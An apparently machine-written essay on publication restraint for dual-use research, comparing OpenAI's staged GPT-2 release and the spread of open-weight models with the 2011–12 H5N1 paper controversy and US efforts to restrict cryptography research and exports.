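# Restraint in publishing dual-use research and the spread of open-weight AI models

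## What is being compared, and what did AI researchers expect?

Dual-use research is research with legitimate uses that could also help someone do serious harm. Scientists who see such a danger in their own results sometimes practice publication restraint, which means delaying a paper, cutting details from it or showing it only to a few people. Biologists and computer security researchers have argued for years about when restraint is right, and around 2018 some AI researchers began to ask whether their field needed it.

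In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, training data and code because it feared that people would use the program to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The full model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics. OpenAI released it later that year, and the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the worry misplaced in retrospect in *Our principles*.

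By the end of 2026, anyone could download AI models that were a few months behind the best in the world. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared its score on an index of AI capabilities with the scores of models available only through their developers' services. The first of those models to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

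Companies that publish models for download did not generally adopt the restraint that OpenAI tried in 2019. Whether that matters or is surprising depends partly on what restraint had achieved in other fields and partly on what AI researchers had expected of it.

### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its task well. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service.

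Open-weight does not mean open source. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the training data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The missing information matters a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but it matters less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and change it.

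A model that is free to download may still be too large to run at home. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand for the enormous model had exceeded the company's computing capacity. Once the weights are published, other organisations can supply that capacity by hosting the model on their own machines, and they can modify it as they like.

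The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer, limit how fast anyone uses the service, repair a fault in the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes these controls because each download is a complete copy on someone else's machine. The developer cannot see what people do with that copy or make them install an update. The new holder can also train the model further, and may undo its safeguards in the process. If the developer later deletes the original file, the downloaded copies remain and people can still make more.

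Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, pointed out that a researcher can always release something later but can never call it back. On its own, this seems to favour waiting whenever the harm is uncertain. But Crootof, a law professor, also noted that nobody can foresee every misuse of a general technology, so applying that rule strictly would delay a great deal of useful work.

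Waiting also achieves little if someone else is about to publish the same thing. The chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge without its publication is called counterfactual possession, and the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do is called marginal risk. OpenAI knew in 2019 that other researchers had the skill to reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to reduce the number who would do so at first and to give the field time to talk.

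The frontier, in what follows, means the most capable models publicly available at a given time. It leaves out whatever companies have built and not yet released. How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the yardstick:

- On the general index that Raschka used, five major open-weight models since 2024 were between 64 and 175 days behind when their weights came out.
- Mozilla put the lag at a little over four months, judging by the length of the tasks that models can complete.
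- On cybersecurity tasks, where misuse is an obvious worry, the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave that estimate for the research group Epoch AI.

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) had said only that the gap was less than a year. By any of these figures, defenders do not have very long to prepare.

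### Forms of restraint

People who disagree about restraint often have different things in mind. The forms below run roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

- Delay. The author publishes everything, but later. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells its maker first and goes public once a repair exists. Staged release does the same for models: the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and the full version after a period of study.
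- Redaction. The author announces a result but leaves out what a reader would need to repeat it. Anthropic (2026) did this on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist and kept their methods to themselves.
- Limited sharing. The full result goes only to recipients whom the author has chosen. Structured access is the related arrangement for models, in which people use a model under the developer's control without getting the weights.
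- Prepublication review. Somebody examines a result for security risk before it appears. The strictness depends on the reviewer's powers. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which reviewed two disputed papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011, advises the government and cannot forbid publication.
- Licence. The law forbids release without official permission. Export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or information abroad, is the best-known case, and governments applied it to cryptography.
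- Ban. Nobody may publish the result, or nobody may do the work in the first place. In the 1970s biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. That ban was voluntary and temporary.

The ranking is rough, since an author who delays for ten years holds back more than a reviewer who approves everything. The decision-maker does change along the list, however. An author can delay, redact or share selectively without asking anyone, so these forms are quick to adopt and just as quick to abandon. They also don't stop anyone else with the same result from publishing it.

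Some forms of restraint don't work well for model weights. Scientists can still learn something from a paper without its methods section, but a model missing a large part of its weights is close to useless. The closest equivalent to redaction is publishing a smaller model. If a company wants outsiders to have the full weights, its remaining options are to delay the release, have the model reviewed first, or share the weights with a short list of recipients, who would all have to guard the file.

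### The argument about openness before GPT-2

AI researchers in the 2010s published freely. Crootof described openness as a norm that early leaders of machine learning had deliberately created so that others could check each advance and build on it. Companies that wanted the most talented people also had a self-interested reason to be open. Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build a reputation. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all let their staff present current work at conferences and post it online.

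The consensus was already weakening when *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported disagreement about openness, both among people who worked on AI safety and among people who did not. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, but others feared such wide access.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked which side was right and reached different answers for different periods. For the near term, Bostrom concluded that "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable", because free code and ideas would spread useful techniques faster. Bostrom allowed that misuses such as cyberattacks and autonomous weapons might justify exceptions. But basic AI research seldom serves a single application, so it is hard to publish only the harmless part.

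Bostrom's long-term worry was that openness would increase competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems near the frontier. If the leading developer then needs six months to make a very advanced system safe, it cannot pause that long without losing its lead to rivals close behind. More rivals also make it more likely that one of them will proceed without the safeguards. Bostrom weighed this against the chance that openness would keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI, and against the help that outside researchers could give with safety.

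Bostrom thought a developer could possibly have both by publishing now and closing later. Early results would spread widely anyway before the dangerous stage arrived, so publishing them would do little harm. But a developer that can close whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share. Openness might also be hard to reverse if it became customary or if developers made commitments they could not easily drop.

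All this mainly concerned source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Bostrom mostly feared a race between developers of superintelligent machines, whereas OpenAI acted in 2019 because it feared that strangers would misuse a finished product. These fears call for different kinds of restraint. Withholding a model's weights keeps the product from strangers, but it does little to slow a rival who can read the paper and train a similar model.

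### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

In February 2018, a year after a workshop in Oxford, twenty-six researchers from universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a civil liberties group) and OpenAI published a report devoted to the misuse of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) asked, among other things, whether AI researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons. It did not conclude that they should. It stressed the benefits of openness, warned companies against using security as a cover for commercial secrecy, and suggested several arrangements for further study.

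One idea was prepublication risk assessment, which meant considering what could happen if a capability became widely available before deciding how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues described this as normal in biotechnology and computer security. They wondered whether it was premature for AI, since few critical systems depended on AI and nobody knew which research was most dangerous. They also imagined institutions that would hold a paper until safeguards were ready while preserving its authors' credit for being first. Without that protection, researchers who wait risk losing credit for the discovery to someone who publishes sooner.

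Another was central access, an early version of structured access. Customers would use a capability through a provider's computers, under terms that forbade misuse and with speed limits that made large-scale abuse harder. Brundage and colleagues noted that outsiders might reconstruct a model by querying it many times, and that the arrangement would concentrate power in the providers. They also asked whether the technology gap was wide enough to stop people without access from developing the capability independently. Central access depends on that gap, because if a comparable model is free to download a few months later, the provider's terms bind only people who don't want to wait or who prefer the convenience.

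They proposed, thirdly, that trusted organisations might share dangerous results among themselves, much as companies exchange information about cyberattacks.

The report used biology as a model for how to conduct the argument. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties, such as a virus's ability to spread, and biologists had disputed how much of it to disclose. Brundage and colleagues called this kind of discussion "healthy and necessary", but they did not claim that biologists had settled on the right rule or that holding back papers had made anyone safer.

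AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose computers, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. From these similarities, Brundage and colleagues inferred that the default controls on AI might come to resemble those that governments had placed on cryptography. But they added that this might be a path to avoid, citing the difficulty of regulating cryptography and network security tools through export controls.

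The analogy is good for algorithms and weaker for weights. A competent reader can implement an algorithm from a description. The weights of a frontier model come from a long and expensive training run, and a description of that run is not enough to reproduce them. In that respect, weights are easier to keep secret than cryptography was, at least until the developer decides to publish them. The report hardly separated the two. Its scale of openness ran from a vague description of an achievement to "source code, trained models, tutorials", grouped together at the most open end.

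### Forecasts and proposals

Risk assessment, central access and trusted sharing were proposals, so they would not count as failed predictions if nobody adopted them. The report made fewer actual forecasts. Brundage and colleagues expected developers and regulators to notice the dual-use nature of AI and to impose more limits on access to powerful systems, perhaps only after a serious attack or scandal. They doubted that limiting the spread of code would fully succeed on its own, because not everyone would comply and well-funded actors could steal what they wanted. These forecasts do not include the possibility that companies near the frontier would give their best models away as a business strategy. Counting this as imperfect compliance would be a stretch, because there was no rule against it for the companies to break.

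In 2018, when OpenAI issued its Charter, a statement of principles, it was publishing most of its research. It wrote there that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI was predicting its own conduct, so it could make the prediction come true. In February 2019, it quoted this sentence from the Charter to explain why it was holding back GPT-2.

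These expectations came from a small and overlapping group. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked on the 2018 report and were also credited on the GPT-2 announcement. In October 2019 Crootof reviewed the many new sets of ethical principles for AI and found few that even allowed for limited publication. Crootof's examples were the 2018 report, OpenAI's Charter and a draft checklist from a European Union expert group. Only a few people in the field expected restraint, and some of them were in a position to practise it.

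Five of their expectations are definite enough to check against what happened.

1. Limits on access to powerful AI will increase. Brundage and colleagues expected this of developers and regulators alike. It is right if more of the most capable models come with restrictions on who may use them and for what, and wrong if people can freely obtain models of similar rank. Both can be true at once, so closed and open-weight models need separate verdicts.
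2. Limiting the spread of AI code will not be enough to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues wrote that such efforts were unlikely to "succeed fully", which sets a low bar, since a single leak would clear it. It is more informative to ask how the limits failed: through theft, through independent rediscovery, or because developers chose to publish.
3. Controls on AI will come to resemble the controls on cryptography. This was a "might", and one that Brundage and colleagues hoped to see avoided. A licence requirement for exporting weights or AI software would count in its favour. Rules on computer chips would count for much less, because the resemblance lay in immaterial things that run on ordinary hardware.
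4. OpenAI will publish less of its research, for reasons of safety and security. The quantity is fairly easy to check and the motive is not, because a company with products to sell has commercial reasons for silence too. The best evidence would be a case in which OpenAI named a specific danger and gave something up by withholding the result.
5. If AI development stays open, more actors will hold systems near the frontier, and attackers will be able to do significantly more harm. The first half is Bostrom's. The second comes from Brundage and colleagues, who had the following five years in mind. The halves could come apart, if capable models spread widely but helped defenders as much as attackers. And the forecast was about the ability to cause harm, which can grow for some time before anyone makes use of it.

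## What happened when two bird flu papers were held back in 2011–12?

In 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was devastating bird populations. It rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Epstein (2025) recalls in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* the fear that the virus, which did not spread between humans, might evolve to do so.

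Two research groups were studying whether bird flu could become able to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid for both studies.

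Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press covered the story enthusiastically, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. It soon emerged that he had submitted a paper with the full details to the journal *Science*. Kawaoka had sent a similar one to *Nature*.

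### The advice to withhold details

Accounts differ on how the papers reached the NSABB. According to Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, the White House's security staff saw the manuscripts and alerted the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the board for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the editors of the two journals asked. Both could be true. Either way, the request came after the experiments were over, while the authors were waiting to publish.

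Ehrlich, a retired judge, thought that NIAID should have seen the problem well before that. In 2007 the NSABB had proposed a system for spotting such research, and these experiments clearly fell within its categories. But according to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, no US administration had officially responded to the proposal by late 2011.

The board spent hundreds of hours on the two papers in closed meetings. On 20 December 2011 it announced its unanimous advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board had asked whether the knowledge could help someone make a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. It judged that the benefits for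 vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify that risk. It also worried, though less, about accidents in other laboratories that might try to copy the work.

HHS agreed with the board. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of dual-use risk. The NSABB could only advise, so withholding the results depended on the cooperation of the journals and the authors.

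*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the plan was to publish the redacted papers in March 2012 and give the complete versions to certain authorised researchers. This sharing mattered because the people who could best use the details were health officials, many of them outside the United States, who were watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. But there was no system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the material securely, and without one, redaction would have kept the details from the intended recipients too. At the end of March the board was still asking the government to create such a system, and it warned that many of the difficulties were legal.

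### The pause and the reversal

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on any work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their research as safe and important, but acknowledged the intense public debate and wanted time to find solutions. The pause did not settle what should happen to the two papers.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a technical meeting in February to clarify the facts and discuss who should have access to the viruses and the findings. The authors presented data they had not made public and corrected some misunderstandings about their results, then revised both manuscripts. HHS called the NSABB back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, where members questioned the authors, heard from flu experts, journal editors and foreign governments, and received a classified security briefing.

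This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. Both sides explained their reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), and they disagreed about three things.

- **How dangerous the viruses were.** The majority now believed that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They concluded that nobody could use the papers to cause serious harm in the near term. The minority read the same revised paper from Fouchier and thought his viruses appeared to be about as harmful as the natural strain, which often kills people. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because the viruses in that study were less virulent.
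- **How soon the results would help.** New information about the virus in the wild had persuaded the majority that knowing these mutations could improve surveillance and guide decisions about vaccines. The minority pointed out that wild viruses might evolve along quite different lines. They also thought that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that a focus on the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones.
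- **What secrecy would cost.** The majority feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would become less willing to cooperate. That was a serious worry, because preparing for a flu pandemic depends on countries sharing what they find.

The minority agreed that international cooperation was essential and that the government needed better policies and a way to share sensitive results selectively, but they still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. So the diplomatic argument probably did not decide the vote on its own, and the disagreement was mostly about what the viruses could do and how soon the knowledge would be useful. What the viruses could do was a factual question, but the eighteen people voting could not agree on the answer even though they were well briefed and had the manuscript.

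The reversal was also narrower than it looked. The board still held that some results are too dangerous to publish, and it found that even the revised papers raised dual-use concerns. It said that Fouchier's paper should not add any information that would enable someone to make a virus with both dangerous properties. The main change since December was in the board's understanding of the results. Its original advice had rested on manuscripts that the authors later had to clarify.

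Secrecy made all this harder. The meetings were closed for good reasons, but Ehrlich describes leaks, some inaccurate, and commentary from people who had not read the papers. Members could not correct the errors without breaking confidentiality, and the board's credibility suffered.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The pause on experiments lasted longer. Casadevall and Shenk noted a US government proposal that summer to continue it indefinitely. In October, NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, still wanted researchers to hold off until everyone had got the matter right, while three H5N1 researchers opposed any extension, according to CIDRAP's *Experts ponder H5N1 research moratorium issues*. The scientists ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began.

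### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier had also needed permission from the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block his paper but had no law that let them, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. However, a 2009 European Union export control regulation required a licence for exporting certain materials and technical data that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and highly pathogenic bird flu was on its list. The Dutch government took the view that sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as an export.

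Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $100,000 if he published without one. He then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012, four weeks after the NSABB's vote.

Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. The regulation makes exceptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain, and Erasmus argued that both applied. Fouchier said he had been trying to understand how the virus could spread between mammals and that his methods were well known. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", that judges should read the exceptions narrowly, and that scientists do not get to decide whether their own work is basic, as reported in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on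 publishing H5N1 findings*.

Erasmus had stronger arguments than the one about basic research. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had helped write the country's biosecurity code of conduct, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had been inconsistent, calling the work fundamental in some settings and saying in others that its purpose was to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. This is a common problem with distinguishing basic from applied research, since scientists have good reason to stress practical benefits when they apply for money.

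But the ruling would have had awkward consequences. Fouchier pointed out that the regulation applied across the European Union and covered a long list of pathogens, so hundreds of papers a year might need a licence. Yet he could carry on with planned work on H7N9, a different bird flu that had just killed dozens of people in China, because it was not on the list. Formally, an author who published in a Dutch journal might need no licence, although readers everywhere could see the paper online within minutes.

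In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. It held that Erasmus had no reason to sue because it had already received its licence, and that the lower court should not have taken the case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. To get a ruling on those questions, a scientist would have to go to court before obtaining a licence, either after a refusal or instead of applying.

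The Dutch government considered its approach vindicated, but van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, saw a "continuing lack of clarity about the legal basis". In the 2015–16 parliamentary session, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that researchers must still check before publishing whether they need an export licence.

### How long the delay lasted, and why it was possible

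The NSABB's advice to redact stood for just over three months, from 20 December 2011 to 30 March 2012. Kawaoka's paper was published between four and five months after the December announcement, and Fouchier's about six months after. These figures probably overstate how much restraint delayed the papers, because journals take time to review and edit any paper. The full versions came out two and three months, respectively, after the planned date for the redacted ones.

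Four circumstances made even this delay possible.

1. Very few laboratories were involved. Two groups had the result, and 39 people were enough to announce a pause for this line of research. The work also required special containment facilities, and US agencies inspected those that handled the virus there.
2. Both groups wanted to publish in one of two leading journals. Ehrlich observed that editors were by default the people who decided what appeared, since nobody else had that job. An author could have posted the paper online instead, which US law did not prevent, but would have lost much of the credit that a scientific career depends on.
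3. A public agency had paid for the research. This gave HHS a reason to get involved and, presumably, gave the scientists a reason to listen, since they would want grants in the future.
4. The NSABB already existed. It had members from both science and security, a published method for weighing risks and benefits, and a way to discuss papers in confidence. The government did not have to set up a committee while the journals waited.

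Apart from the Dutch licence, none of this was legally required. Scientists and editors accepted the delay, and either group could probably have ended it.

It is less clear that a permanent redaction would have worked. Two groups had reached similar results at about the same time, which suggests that others were fairly likely to get there without the papers. The board noted that both groups had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably consider similar experiments. Fouchier had also already told a conference that such a result was possible, and knowing that alone might help a competent rival.

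The delay gave the authors time to explain their results and the government time to produce a policy. Both papers were eventually published, so this case can't show whether lasting secrecy would have prevented any harm.

### Controls move from papers to funding

In March 2012 the NSABB concluded that dual-use problems should be found early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the US government issued a policy along those lines on 29 March, during the board's meeting. The policy applied to federally funded research that used any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven worrying effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The funding agency had to weigh the risks and benefits of such a project and approve a plan to reduce the risks. If the plan was not enough, the agency could refuse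 to fund the project. Epstein notes that the policy would have caught the H5N1 studies when the scientists first proposed them.

Funding is a more convenient place to intervene because the government can attach conditions to its own money without a new law, and if it never pays for an experiment, there may be no result to suppress. But the government then has to judge the danger of findings that do not exist yet. Some researchers objected to rules about what a project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce, saying that if they knew the outcome, they would not need to do the experiment. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on a forecast.

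HHS added stricter conditions for funding H5N1 research in February 2013. Projects likely to make the virus transmissible between mammals through the air now had to meet seven criteria and be approved at department level, above the agency that wanted to fund them. For Epstein, the most important criterion is that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Otherwise scientists might create a threat that would never have existed and then study how to defend against it. Another criterion was that researchers expected to share the results broadly, so a project whose findings would have to stay secret was not supposed to be funded.

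In 2014 the argument shifted from misuse to accidents. US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research on potential pandemic viruses, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain such viruses. One group of scientists called for curtailing work on new pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely. In October the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

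This shift helps explain why publication became a smaller part of the debate, because redacting a paper may hinder a terrorist but does not prevent the virus from escaping from the laboratory where researchers made it.

The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a new review framework based on White House guidance from that January. The framework covered any pathogen that researchers might enhance into a likely cause of a pandemic, instead of naming particular viruses. It also required researchers to expect that results would be "responsibly communicated", whereas the 2013 wording had been "broadly shared". Epstein reads this change as a recognition that broad sharing could sometimes make misuse more likely.

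HHS reviewed four proposals under the framework in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that the low number of reviews surprised people who had helped to write the policy. The number also seems low given a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create pathogens covered by the framework. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work was escaping review, and the survey doesn't show which.

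The COVID-19 pandemic and the dispute over its origin drew new attention to the rules. In May 2024 the White House merged the separate policies into one and widened the definition of research that needed special review. It also dropped the requirement that a new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein found difficult to explain. Institutions had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work.

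### What the 2026 policy says about publication and AI

The replacement took more than a year. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research meets the definition if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and could also cause significant harm to society. Borderline projects can be funded only after a new independent body confirms that they do not meet the definition. Researchers and institutions that break the rules may lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

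Greater transmissibility is one of the seven outcomes, so the H5N1 studies would very likely be ineligible for government funding today.

Reactions were mixed. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. Much also depended on guidance that agencies had until mid-November to write. In its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready.

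The policy has far less force over publication. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" examining such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that their funding required. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. But no board has to approve a paper, and the policy requires nothing like the Dutch licence, although existing export controls still apply. Fifteen years after the NSABB took up the H5N1 manuscripts, the decision to publish still rests mainly with authors and editors.

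The policy also mostly excludes research done without federal money. Institutions that take no federal funds are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and those that don't may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later. An interagency group is to consider whether to regulate privately funded work. Such regulation would require new legal authority.

On AI, the policy treats designing an organism on a computer differently from making it. The usual rules apply if a proposal includes plans to create a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. Purely computational research is not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. This exemption explicitly includes developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor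 developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project. The policy also sets no rule on whether researchers may publish the weights of a model they build.

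## What did attempts to restrict cryptography achieve?

Cryptography is the science of codes that keep information secret. Until the 1970s, governments did almost all the work in the field. In the United States, this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. When university researchers took up the subject, the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would realise that it was breaking the ones they already used. It also feared that academics would discover the principles behind American codes.

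The US government tried to influence what researchers published, mostly by persuasion, with little effect. It also required licences to export encryption products. Those controls stayed strict until 2000 and had a far larger effect, much of it on Americans.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, called RSA after their initials. It is secure because a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but would take impossibly long to recover them from their product. The NSA wrote in an internal history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), that it had regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified,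 although it accepted that they had worked without access to secret material.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would present new work. Meyer pointed out that US arms export rules covered cryptography, and suggested that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

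The universities took the threat seriously. Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was legal, but warned Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman gave the talk on behalf of two graduate students, whom Stanford might have found harder to defend. Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Rivest, at MIT, stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper on the advice of lawyers. The conference went ahead in October, the government did nothing, and the MIT group resumed its mailings. By then secrecy was hopeless, because *Scientific American* had described RSA in August and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the details.

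The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office must keep an application secret if the head of a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later he received a secrecy order, which meant he could go to prison for two years if he told anyone but federal agents how the device worked. The order included no reasons and no end date. The government lifted it in June 1978 after protests in the press.

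Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter, called the order "a bureaucratic error" because the material had already appeared in print. Middle managers had been making such decisions, so Inman set up a senior board to check them. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) did not accept a mid-level mistake as an excuse, because the law made the head of the agency responsible. In the same year as the first order, Inman had also personally approved one against some Seattle engineers who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. His reviewers had disagreed, and he thought the agency should err on the side of security. That order lasted only until October.

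By 1980 the NSA had just seven secrecy orders in force, and six of them covered inventions more than forty years old. The patent law also could not stop anyone from publishing an invention without applying for a patent.

Inman wanted something stronger, and first sought a law for cryptography similar to the Atomic Energy Act. That act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The NSA's history describes Inman's bill as "dead on arrival". The Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over commerce and universities. In May 1978 the Justice Department had also advised, in an internal memorandum, that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export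 Controls, and the First Amendment*, notes that the memorandum was not binding. Still, it suggests that an American agency would have struggled to defend the kind of licence that the Dutch government later demanded from Fouchier.

So Inman had to rely on persuasion. He told Congress in 1980 that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and that he did not think any system would work unless the researchers agreed to it.

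### How voluntary review worked

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members were mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators. They included Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

The NSA asked the group to assume that some published research could endanger national security, because the evidence was secret. The members never sought security clearances, so they could not check the assumption. They accepted it provisionally and voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint. An outside mathematician who observed one meeting complained that few of the members knew any cryptology, and compared them to biologists assessing research in physics.

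The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, and proposed a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would consult the scientific societies and announce which topics interested it. An author working on one of them would send the manuscript to the agency at the same time as to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who objected could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could decline to take part, and those who took part did not have to do what the agency asked.

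The qualifier "to the extent feasible" meant that an author whose manuscript came back with deletions might have had to take the reasons on trust. The NSA had been similarly guarded before the Meyer letter, when Hellman tried to avoid interfering with its work but its staff would not say which areas of research he should leave alone. Presumably the answer would itself have been revealing.

Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that someone could apply to a working system. He told Congress that the two often differed little in computer science, because anyone with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that the voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that withholding results would damage the field. He thought the NSA should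 simply "stay ahead of others".

His fear of compulsion did not come true, but it was reasonable. Pierce reports that the agency threatened to enforce restrictive laws when many researchers did not cooperate.

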